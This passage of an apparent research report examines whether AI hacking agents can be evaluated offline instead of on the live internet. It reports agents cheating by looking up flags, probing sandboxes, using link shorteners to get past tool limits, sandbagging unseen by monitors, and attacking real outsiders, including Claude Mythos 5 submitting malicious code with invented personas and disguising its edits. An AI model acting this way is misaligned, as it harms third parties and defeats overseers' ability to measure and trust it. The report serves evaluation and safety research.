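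Newer collections are much larger. The one used in *CORE* (2026) has 553 million documents, over 5,000 times as many as the original. Its builders gathered the documents independently of the questions, so it better imitates the live web, which nobody arranged for the test. But they kept only questions for which the collection supported every step. FutureSearch, the company behind *Deep Research Bench*, now has agents research 2,386 forecasting questions in a frozen collection of web pages.

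### What live web tests add

Live tests are not automatically a reliable standard either. The makers of some web agents had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. To check whether web agents were as good as reported, Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every attempt by six agents. Operator succeeded 61% of the time and Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 56% of the time. The other four succeeded about 30% of the time, including Browser Use, which had a reported score near 90%.

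Both benchmarks use live websites, so this drop does not show a difference between frozen and live pages. The drop came partly from WebVoyager's easier tasks. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also sometimes marked a task as solved when the agent had falsely reported success. A study that compares frozen and live environments therefore has to use the same tasks and marking for both, or a difference in tasks or marking could be mistaken for an effect of the environment.

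Live tests also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from a benchmark published in 2023 and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Later scores on Online-Mind2Web are also hard to compare with the first ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 combinations of models and control programs on it, and the best reached 42.3%, well below Operator's earlier result. The websites, control programs and marking may all have changed in between, so the lower score is not evidence that agents got worse.

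Training results give indirect and conflicting evidence about transfer. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that agents trained on static or simulated web data did consistently worse than those trained on the live web, but the agents came from different teams and differed in other ways too. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) reports that search agents trained in its sandbox could generalise to commercial search. Kar and colleagues trained a model only on recorded sites and raised its success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 28.6% to 35.3%, although a model trained on their generated sites reached 39.2%.

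*WebHarbor* trained a small model only on copies of websites, and it averaged 75.8% on two live benchmarks. A model from the same starting point trained on live sites averaged 70.6%, but that figure came from an earlier paper, so the two models were probably tested on the websites at different times. These results show that skills learned offline can work on real websites, but they don't show whether an agent's offline score matches its live score, which a tester needs to know.

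### OpenAI's stored web

According to Huxiu, OpenAI built the stored web it described in October by saving and indexing a large amount of web content, so that models can practise searching and browsing offline. The pages can come from real websites. Models can also run code and operate a computer, using only the tools, files and services each task allows. OpenAI uses this offline setup for all reinforcement learning of its frontier models.

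Prokerala's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that live internet access is useful for teaching web skills but gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect outside systems. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to keep live access disabled during training until it has developed stronger security.

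None of these accounts includes the number of pages, their dates or the share of requests for which no page is stored. They also do not describe whether forms and logins work, or compare a model's performance on the stored and live web. Without this information, outsiders cannot estimate how much a score from this environment would change on the real internet.

Huxiu describes a September incident in which an internal OpenAI model had to identify a person from biographical clues. When its search tool found no match, the model looked for other connections and eventually reached an outside chatbot, though researchers had not asked it to test the network's limits. Gaps in a snapshot could prompt similar behaviour.

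### Which parts of an attack a snapshot can test

Snapshots are best suited to reading. An offensive agent can search stored manuals, security warnings and public source code, then use what it learns against a cyber range that runs the real software. Testers can also control what the agent reads in ways that are impossible on the live web. Bosse and colleagues blocked pages that contained worked answers for about a quarter of their tasks, and security testers could likewise block published solutions to hacking puzzles.

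Testers can also use the snapshot's date to control what an agent can look up. If the snapshot was taken before a flaw was published, an agent that exploits the flaw cannot have looked it up there. The flaw may still appear in the model's training data, so testers also have to check when that data ends. To estimate what an attacker could do today, they would need a recent snapshot that includes the latest warnings.

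A snapshot can also support passive research, in which the agent learns about a target without contacting the target's own systems. The agent might learn from a job advertisement which software a company uses, or find the names of its administrators in a conference programme. But most cyber ranges simulate invented companies, which have no pages on the real web. Testers can write such pages and add them to the snapshot, but they will probably include too little of the irrelevant or outdated material that surrounds useful clues about a real company. They could instead store pages about a real organisation that has agreed to take part, but these may include personal information about its staff.

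Interacting with a server is different because the agent needs to see how the server responds to its actions. The table compares a snapshot with a self-hosted copy that runs the target's software.

| What the agent does | Snapshot | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads manuals and security warnings | Yes, if stored | Only if the site contains them |
| Collects public facts about a target | Yes, if stored or added | Only facts on that site |
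| Alters requests to look for a flaw | No | Yes |
| Tries a password | Shows the attempt, not whether it would work | Yes, for accounts on the copy |
| Uploads a file or changes data | Shows the attempt, not its effect | Yes |

A replay program can log every request, including those it can't answer, so testers can see that an agent tried to log in to somebody's website. This may be important evidence of the agent's propensity to attack, but testers can't score the attempt as a success or a failure, because the program had no recorded response to it. Recordings of web traffic also omit connections that don't use the web, such as remote administration of a server, so a scan of the target's other services would find nothing.

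Much of what an attacker does online, such as creating accounts, sending emails and publishing code, involves more than reading pages but stops short of breaking into a server. These actions all require a service that accepts the agent's input and acts on it, and sometimes a person who replies.

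## Simulated services and simulated people

To register an account on a code-hosting site, an agent looks up the site's address, fills in a form, waits for an email and enters the confirmation code from it. An offline test therefore needs substitutes for name lookup, the login system and email. Other tasks need a payment service or a package mirror, which is a local copy of the public repositories from which programmers install software. AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, so testers will probably leave some out.

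Even name lookup can lead an agent out of the simulated network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which engineers invented a company name that matched a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the agent both the name and the target's internal addresses. The agents stayed inside the simulated network in the vast majority of runs but left it in a handful. A local name server avoids the confusion by pointing the invented name at the imitation company, regardless of who owns the name on the real internet.

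Testers can build a substitute service from fixed replies, a script that keeps records, the real software, or a language model that makes up the replies. The registration errand goes differently with each.

### Fixed replies and scripts

INetSim is a program that sends default responses on many standard network ports. According to the technical publisher Packt, its file-transfer service accepts any username and password, then lets the user upload, download and list files. The default address that INetSim returns for name lookups can be changed, according to aldeid's setup guide. REMnux's *Services* lists INetSim with FakeNet-NG, another program that imitates the services malware contacts.

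If an agent tried to register on a site through INetSim, it would get an address for the site's name, as it would for a misspelled one, and then a default page with no sign-up form. It could not create an account, and no email would arrive. With fixed replies, as with a web snapshot, evaluators can see that an agent tried to log in but not whether its password would have worked.

A script that stores state can simulate much more. It can create an unconfirmed account, put a code in the agent's mailbox and activate the account when the agent enters that code. But it may respond unrealistically when the agent does something the designer did not plan for. Suppose the agent requests a second code and then enters the first. A real site might cancel the first code when it sends the second, but a carelessly written script would accept both. The agent would then have found a security flaw that exists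 only in the script.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how closely such substitutes can match real services. They imitated the tools that agents use to operate apps such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar app. One version of the Lark tools relied only on the documentation. For the other, the team recorded how the real service handled valid and deliberately faulty requests, and a language model wrote a program to reproduce that behaviour. The team checked both versions against 50 real requests, giving the substitute the same data that Lark had held for each one.

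| Basis of the imitation | Agreed with Lark | Valid requests wrongly rejected | Faulty requests wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 58% | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Recorded replies | 94% | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The documentation-only version did little better than chance. It also returned generic error messages where Lark returns specific codes, and a hacking agent depends on such details. Both kinds of mistake in the table would distort a security test, because a wrong rejection closes a route that is open on the real service and a wrong acceptance looks like a weakness.

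The 94% is impressive, although with 50 requests the true rate could be as low as about 83%. The faults in the requests were also predictable, such as a missing field or a number out of range. An attacker looks for requests that nobody anticipated, and the program has no recorded replies to imitate for those.

### Running the real service

If testers install GitLab and a mail server on their own machines, registration works almost exactly as it does on other GitLab servers. GitLab creates the account and emails a code to the agent's mailbox through the mail server. GitLab's own software also determines whether an expired or reused code works.

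The remaining differences lie outside the software. Besides using bot detection, a public site may limit the number of accounts from one address, and a large mail provider may treat a message from an unknown server as spam. Registration on the local copy is therefore easier unless testers add these obstacles. How much of a service they can host varies:

| Service | What testers can run | What is still missing |
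|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | A real name server with invented entries | Most of the internet's other names |
| Package mirror | Real packages | Packages nobody copied, and people who install what the agent publishes |
| Mail | A real mail server | Recipients, and the big providers' filters |
| Code hosting | GitLab with copies of real projects | The projects' maintainers |
| Login | Open-source login software | Commercial providers' checks for suspicious logins |
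| Payment | A real shop's checkout page | Banks and their fraud checks |

Payment is the hardest of these services to host, because a real payment depends on a bank's approval. Testers can write a script that approves or declines test cards, but then whether the agent can pay depends on the testers' own rules. Package mirrors are much easier because they hold copies of the real files. If a tool has been copied to the mirror, the agent can install it and it will work as it would for an attacker.

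### Replies made up by a language model

A language model can answer any request, including ones no designer foresaw. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) prompts a model to act as the environment, reusing results from a reference conversation where they fit and generating reasonable ones otherwise.

An early example was ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. They used GPT-4 to simulate tools from descriptions of what each one does, so that they could look for dangerous mistakes without connecting an agent to real accounts. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it found could really happen and that the rest were false alarms. The figure leaves out any real failures that the simulation hid.

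In the registration errand, a model could easily write a convincing confirmation email, but it would then have to accept only the code it sent and still recognise the account an hour later. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) raises a related concern, that the same request may get different replies at different times. It addresses this by including earlier requests and replies in the simulator's prompt. That suits its short tasks, but a hacking run of several hundred steps would produce a very long prompt.

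Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as simulators in *EnvSimBench*, using 400 actions from 167 small software environments, including a phone login system with one-time codes. Each prompt contained the exact stored data and the program code for the action, which is more information than a simulator usually has. The models had to predict the reply and the changes to the data, and the team compared their predictions with the results of running the code.

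| Changes the action should make | Resulting data exactly right (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

Registering an account probably falls in the third row, since it creates an account, a code, a message and a timestamp. Some models did better in the last row because many of its actions repeat one simple change.

Exact matching is a harsh standard because nobody can predict a timestamp from the code alone, and a timestamp that is wrong by a second would rarely matter to an attacker. The tested models also answered without first reasoning step by step, so newer models that reason may do better. But the tested models also missed changes that follow from the main one. These errors do matter, because if a simulator fails to mark a single-use code as used, the agent can use it again.

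Such errors are hard for the agent or the tester to notice. When an action should have made at least three changes and the model got the data wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of cases. An agent would see "account created" and learn only much later, if at all, that the simulator had no consistent record of the account.

People who use simulated tools for training are less worried, but their reasoning does not carry over to tests of hacking ability. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that "reasonable and consistent" feedback is enough, which is fair for training. If an agent is learning to use a weather service, it hardly matters whether the reported rain in Seattle is real, because the agent still has to choose the right tool, enter the right city and read the answer. But the result of a hacking test often depends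 on whether the real system would have accepted the password.

Invented replies are more useful for testing propensity, because an attempted attack is enough for such a test. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated entire cyber evaluations through a tool called Petri, with no real servers involved. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task, and found that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The simulator still affects the result, because letting the first step of an attack succeed gives the agent a chance to try the second.

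### Background users

An office network without people has unusually little activity, so testers add programs that browse the web, open files and send messages. They do this partly so that defenders have some normal activity to distinguish from an attack. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) used one such tool, GHOSTS, to create five roles, including ordinary office users and "victim" users. The latest version of GHOSTS can also use generative AI to decide what its users do.

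*PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) tested how human these programs look. The researchers trained a classifier on connection records from a university network, and it could tell people's computers from printers, servers and thermostats with over 90% accuracy. They then ran MITRE's Human Plugin, a widely used program for simulating users, on 14 virtual machines. Three versions of the classifier gave the plugin average scores between 0.24 and 0.31, where anything above 0.5 counts as human.

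One reason was that the simulated users exchanged very little data when real people were busy. Scores rose when the team made each simulated user stop for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if for lunch or a meeting. The machines may also have caused part of the original gap, since the simulated users ran on a server version of Linux and the team had removed their Windows tasks.

In a range with active defenders, thin or repetitive background traffic could make an attack easier to spot and the agent look weaker than it is. Simulated users may also leave behind fewer saved passwords and open sessions than real staff do, which makes the network harder to attack. But they are unlikely to report signs of an intrusion, such as a cursor moving by itself, so some attacks could be easier to hide than they would be in a real network.

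Some background users also serve as targets. *ACTING* (2026), which describes a platform for linking cyber ranges, includes harmless users who respond to social engineering (manipulating people to get access) according to a preset profile, such as basic or advanced IT user. This works well for training human defenders, who need a victim to click at the right moment, but it is a nearly circular measure of an agent's skill at deception. If basic users always click and advanced users never do, an agent that writes to everyone will have a success rate equal to the share of basic users the designer chose.

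### Targets of deception

The most faithful way to reproduce a company's mail server is to install the same software. Testers have no equivalent for the company's employees, so they usually use a language model given a description of the person it should play.

The largest comparison of such models with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers dealing with an AI agent in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

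The simulated customers were too helpful. They volunteered order numbers and other details at once, while people tended to begin with a vague request. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a trial on 50 tasks, telling a model how real customers behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6.

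*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would make the results match those from human customers.

A customer wants the agent to succeed, whereas the target of a deception would object if they understood what was happening. A model playing the target might be easy to deceive because it is helpful. But its training also includes many warnings about phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access), which might make it warier than a tired employee. We cannot tell from the customer-service studies which effect is larger.

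*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed during persuasive conversations and compared these changes with those of simulated targets. Ordinary prompted models scored 64 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference. A simulator that kept an explicit estimate of the target's beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81. Tracking beliefs this way may therefore fix the weakness of ordinary prompting, at least for simulating changes of opinion.

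*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online debates in which the original posters had said whether a reply changed their view. Models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. A test with simulated employees could therefore rank an agent that poses as a senior official above one that invents a family emergency, even if the second would do better against real employees. Models were also harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers than when they played the person being persuaded, so a tester's choice of prompt can change the result.

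Neither persuasion study involved anybody giving away a password. A person can firmly believe that phishing is dangerous and still click a link out of habit. Whether they do may depend on how busy they are, whether they were expecting an invoice, and whether a colleague says the message looks odd. A short persona description includes little of this. A hundred personas are also not equivalent to a hundred people if one model plays them all, because they may share the same blind spots.

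How much the error matters depends on the attack. Suppose a simulation suggests that 10% of employees would fall for a message, but the real figure is 2%. For an attack on one particular person, the simulation overstates the chance of success fivefold. If the agent writes to 50 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one falls for it is over 99% in the simulation and still 64% in reality. But real employees also report suspicious messages. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is about 92%, and a simulation that leaves out reporting omits this risk to the attacker.

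Simulated code hosting has the same problem. AISI reports that an agent used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A model playing the maintainer might also have refused, but its response would be weak evidence of how real maintainers behave.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. To test deception, a company could agree to a mock phishing exercise in which staff receive messages that an agent wrote and a human approved. Testers could send the same messages to simulated staff and use the difference in responses to correct later simulated results, as the roboticists did with their simulator. This would only cover single messages. In a longer deception, the agent must answer what the target writes back, so either a human has to approve every reply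 or the agent has to talk to real people unsupervised.

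## How access to the live internet changes a score

Internet access can raise an agent's score in two ways. The agent can use it as an attacker would, to install tools, read documentation and learn about recent flaws. It can also look up a published solution to the task. Only the first would help against a real company, since nobody publishes a walkthrough of its network. Disconnecting the agent removes both, so a lower offline score could mean that the test has become less realistic or more accurate.

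### Help or answer

Whether an agent can fairly use a web page depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose an agent faces an outdated web program and finds a published attack on it. Using that attack is fair if the test measures whether agents can break into companies that neglect updates, because criminals do it too. But if the test measures whether agents can write an attack themselves, the agent has skipped the task. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates.

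CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also describes legitimate uses of the internet in its tests. The most common was installing software packages. On cyber tasks, agents also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers in FactorDB, a public database, to solve cryptography puzzles. The FactorDB lookups are a borderline case, because the database would contain a crucial step of the solution if an earlier player had entered the number from the same puzzle.

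### How often agents cheat

AISI and CAISI define cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, even if the attempt fails. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, in which Hamin and Edelman describe CAISI's results, counts an agent as cheating when it solves a task in a way that undermines the measurement.

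Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

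CAISI searched old test logs, including those from Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks from past competitions. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, had solved tasks by finding flags or walkthroughs online. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to exploit a particular known flaw, several models instead crashed the server by overloading it, which cutting internet access would not prevent.

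The security company dreadnode found much more cheating on Cybench. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The table shows their results from runs with no rule against cheating. AISI's rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Test | What the figure counts | Share of runs |
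|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Tasks solved by cheating | 0.3% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | Tasks solved by cheating | 4.8% |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | Any detected attempt | 7.8–14.1%, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Any detected attempt | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Tasks passed in runs with cheating | 15.4% |

The two figures for successful cheating on Cybench differ by a factor of about 50. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them web search tools. They also counted a pass as cheated whenever the agent had searched its own sandbox for the flag, even if it then solved the task properly. CAISI counted only solutions that it attributed to cheating, and it calls its figures lower bounds.

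These rates do not mean that published scores are inflated by the same amount. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected them.

### What to do with the cheated runs

Testers who find that agents cheated in some runs have to decide how to score those runs. Kouremetis and colleagues count them as failures, which lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The lower figure may understate the agents' capability, because an agent that looked up a solution might have solved the task without it.

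The paper's own experiment suggests that agents often cheated on tasks they could have solved legitimately. When agents were told to solve the tasks legitimately, the rate of clean solves rose to 36.0%. With a stricter warning that cheating meant automatic failure, it was 34.4%. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but it cheated in 11 of those runs. When told not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. This second score suggests that the first was hardly inflated, although the paper describes it as inflated 2.4 times. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so the results for single models are noisy. The rules may also have led agents to cheat in ways that were harder to detect.

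Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports the same pattern in tests by the coding company Cursor on SWE-bench Pro, in which agents repair past bugs in software projects. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published repair in 63% of its successes. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the projects' version histories, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successes with a retrieved repair had made up about 55 points of the original score, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the repair.

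Dropping the cheated runs creates a different bias. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks by itself, fails 20 and looks up the answers to the other 40, half of which it would have solved without looking them up. Its success rate without look-ups would be 60%. Counting the look-ups as failures gives 40%, counting them as successes gives 80%, and dropping them gives 40 out of 60, or 67%. If agents mostly search when they are stuck, dropping those runs leaves a sample with too many easy tasks. The only way to find out what an agent would have done without the answer is to run it again with the answer blocked.

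Cheating can also change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 79.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. After the restrictions, Opus 4.6 led with 76.1% to Composer's 71.6%. Access had added 7.5 points to Composer's score and almost nothing to Opus 4.6's.

### The same hacking tasks with and without access

OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (February 2025) compares an agent with and without web browsing on more than 100 public CTF tasks. For the version without browsing, OpenAI downloaded the necessary packages beforehand and checked that every task was still solvable. The first two columns of figures show the share of tasks solved within 12 attempts, and the last two show the success rate of single attempts.

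| Level of task | Without browsing, 12 attempts | With browsing, 12 attempts | With browsing, one attempt | Same, look-up runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Browsing raised the university-level score by 36 points over 12 attempts. Repeated attempts magnify the effect of looking up solutions because the agent needs to find the solution only once. If it has a 20% chance of finding it in each attempt, it has a 93% chance of finding it at least once in 12.

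After OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions, the model's single-attempt success rate was within the margin of error of its rate without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the gain from browsing came primarily from looking up hints or solutions. This is good evidence that finding answers inflated the score, but weaker evidence that browsing provides no legitimate help. Removing runs introduces the bias described above, and a wide margin of error could hide a modest benefit. Browsing also has little to add when puzzles are self-contained and their packages are already installed. OpenAI found that browsing did help on virology questions with no published answers, because the model found useful information online.

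Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added a web search tool to an existing hacking agent and tested it with three models on 180 old competition puzzles. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solves across 540 combinations of model and puzzle. In the logs, they found 63 cases of copied flags and 8 of copied write-ups, so looking up answers could account for nearly the whole gain. The new agent's instructions were to begin with a search, which may have encouraged copying.

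In one run, the agent installed a software package for the benchmark and read the flag from it. A tester who blocks the web but allows package installation could still leave answers within the agent's reach.

### Does a test need the live internet?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because attackers rely on the internet and scenarios are less realistic without it. AISI connected its agents to the internet for a similar reason.

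Irregular does not measure how much fidelity a test loses when run offline. OpenAI (2026) reports that the Irregular tests in which OpenAI's models reached a real website were meant to be isolated, and that the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. So Irregular had evidently considered at least some of its scenarios usable offline.

Testers can supply much of what agents legitimately look up. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared automated hacking systems on tasks that included a known 2021 flaw in the Apache web server. DeepSeek's V3.2 model could exploit the flaw only inconsistently, but a system that gave it a library of known attacks did so reliably, and such a library works just as well offline. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, were also more consistent than V3.2, presumably because they remembered more about the flaw or reasoned better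 about it.

A model's training data doesn't include flaws published after its cutoff, and a library fills that gap only if testers keep it up to date. Recent security warnings might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's Zero Energy range, where the machines were missing the latest security updates.

An agent's unusual needs are harder to anticipate. A tester might prepare manuals for every program in a network without realising that an agent would want a database of factors. Testers could log failed requests during offline runs to find some of these gaps and fill them before the next round. CAISI now lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites in its cyber tests, while its coding tests are fully offline. It plans to keep monitoring which other sites agents try to reach.

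Irregular's argument is strongest for attacks that depend on current information or outside services, such as a rented server, and weaker for attacks that need only reference material, which testers can copy.

### Solutions the model remembers

Disconnecting an agent from the internet does not remove solutions that its model memorised in training. Recalling a solution is harder to detect than looking one up online because the agent makes no suspicious request. The only sign may be that it tries the right approach unusually early.

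*The SWE-Bench Illusion* asked models to name the file containing a bug, given only a description of the problem. They were up to 76% accurate on a well-known benchmark but at most 53% accurate on projects outside it. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* audited agents that repair vulnerabilities and found that some appeared to reproduce published repairs from memory. The audit reduced the security score of one agent using Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.5% to 14.5%, although it also found problems with the scoring itself.

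To avoid memorised solutions, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live hacking competitions with new puzzles. The agents solved 6.3% of the new puzzles and 14.4% of the old ones. Ratings of the competitions suggest the two sets were broadly similar in difficulty, but the ratings are crude, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

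When Lee and colleagues also told agents to ignore anything they already knew about the old puzzles, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. A drop of that size could be due to chance, and a model may be unable to ignore what it remembers just because it is told to.

Live competitions also make it much harder for a model to look up solutions, because players have not yet published them. But once solutions appear online, the next model may train on them, so testers cannot reuse the same puzzles for years to track progress. Testers can also reduce the chance that a model has trained on the answers by using flaws in real software that researchers disclosed after its training data ended.

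Tests that use only new flaws can also miss part of the danger, because an agent that remembers an attack on old software can use it against any company that still runs that software. In a test of attacks on such companies, that memory is part of the agent's capability, unlike a memorised flag from an old puzzle, which is useless outside that puzzle.

### Separating the effects

A tester could run the same agents on the same tasks with no internet access, with curated offline resources, and with filtered live access. Each version should include old tasks and new ones whose solutions nobody has published. The instructions should state what access the agent has, so that it does not waste steps trying to connect. Every version should have the same computing budget, since reading web pages uses tokens.

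| Tasks | No access | Curated offline resources | Filtered live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45% | 52% | 62% |
| New | 30% | 37% | 40% |

The curated resources add 7 points on both sets. Live access adds another 3 points on the new tasks, where the agent has no solutions to find, so this gain probably comes from useful material that the tester didn't supply offline. On the old tasks, live access adds 10 points, and the extra 7 probably come from solutions that got past the filter. The 15-point gap between old and new tasks without access could reflect memorisation, but the new tasks might be harder. To check, the tester could include a model whose training data ends before the old tasks appeared. If that model does equally well on both sets, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

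*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) describes a system with filtered live access. Its agent attacks a target on a private network and uses a search tool that runs outside that network. The tool removes direct references to the flag and to known write-ups before returning results. In the runs that the team checked by hand, the filter removed everything directly related to the puzzles. The team did not compare scores with and without the tool, so its effect on performance is unknown. Such a tool gives an agent fewer ways to affect outside systems than an open connection does, but it still needs monitoring, since Claude used link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits.

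Small effects would be expensive to measure. With separate runs in each version and the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 385 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference on old tasks, and about 4,100 for the 3-point difference on new tasks. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost to solve Zero Energy, 4,100 runs would cost nearly $700,000 per version. Pairing runs by task would reduce the number needed, but for long attacks testers may learn more from reading the transcripts of a few runs connected to the live internet and checking which pages the agent used.

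## Whether agents act differently when the target is real

Comparing an agent's scores on an emulated internet and the live one is fair only if the agent tries equally hard on both. An agent that can tell them apart, or thinks it can, may try harder on one than the other. Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Agents sometimes mention this belief in their chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. But an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting these remarks gives only a rough measure of evaluation awareness.

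*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. An agent with simulation awareness suspects that the services or people it deals with are imitations. It might attack them more freely than real ones, so a test would overstate the danger. An agent may also suspect that the testers are checking its conduct, such as whether it stays within the limits of its task. If this makes it behave better than usual, the test would understate the danger.

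### Which scores suffer

| What the agent faces | What the agent assumes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | Testers are measuring its skill | Capability looks too low if it fails on purpose |
| A copy | Testers are checking its conduct | Propensity looks too low, and capability may too if it refuses some steps |
| A copy | Nobody can get hurt | Propensity looks too high |
| A real outsider | The outsider is part of the test | The agent may do real harm |
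| A real company that agreed to the test | The company may not have agreed | Capability looks too low if it stops |

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would especially undermine a claim that a model cannot do something, because the tester would mistake holding back for inability. A model can hold back without recognising that it is being tested. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks without saying so and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

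If an agent succeeds less often on real networks than on emulated copies of them, the copies may be too easy. The agent may also have stopped during some live runs because it doubted that it had permission. Testers would have to read the transcripts to distinguish these explanations, and the agent's instructions should state that the network's owner has agreed to the test.

### What an agent can learn from inside a sandbox

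In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI ran the agent in a sandbox with no access to outside networks except the connection to its language model, and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed.

The agent identified AISI, the full name of the employee running the agent, the cloud provider and some of the hardware. It also reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand customised models. Much of this information came from ordinary configuration details that nobody had thought of as revealing. After each round, AISI removed some of the clues, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

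The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work. This shows what an agent can discover when it looks. An agent busy with a hacking task would ordinarily notice less, though it would still explore a lot, since most attacks start with studying the network.

Removing every clue that an environment is a test may not help, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test, as AISI points out. A cyber range with a new company, a nearly empty wiki and no staff has the same problem. Adding clutter and background users would make the range a better copy of a real network and could also make the agent less likely to suspect a test.

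### AISI's July 2026 incident

The opposite mistake, treating real people as part of a test, came to light while AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

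According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%). None of the other five models did so in their combined 44 runs.

The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who use it. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left.

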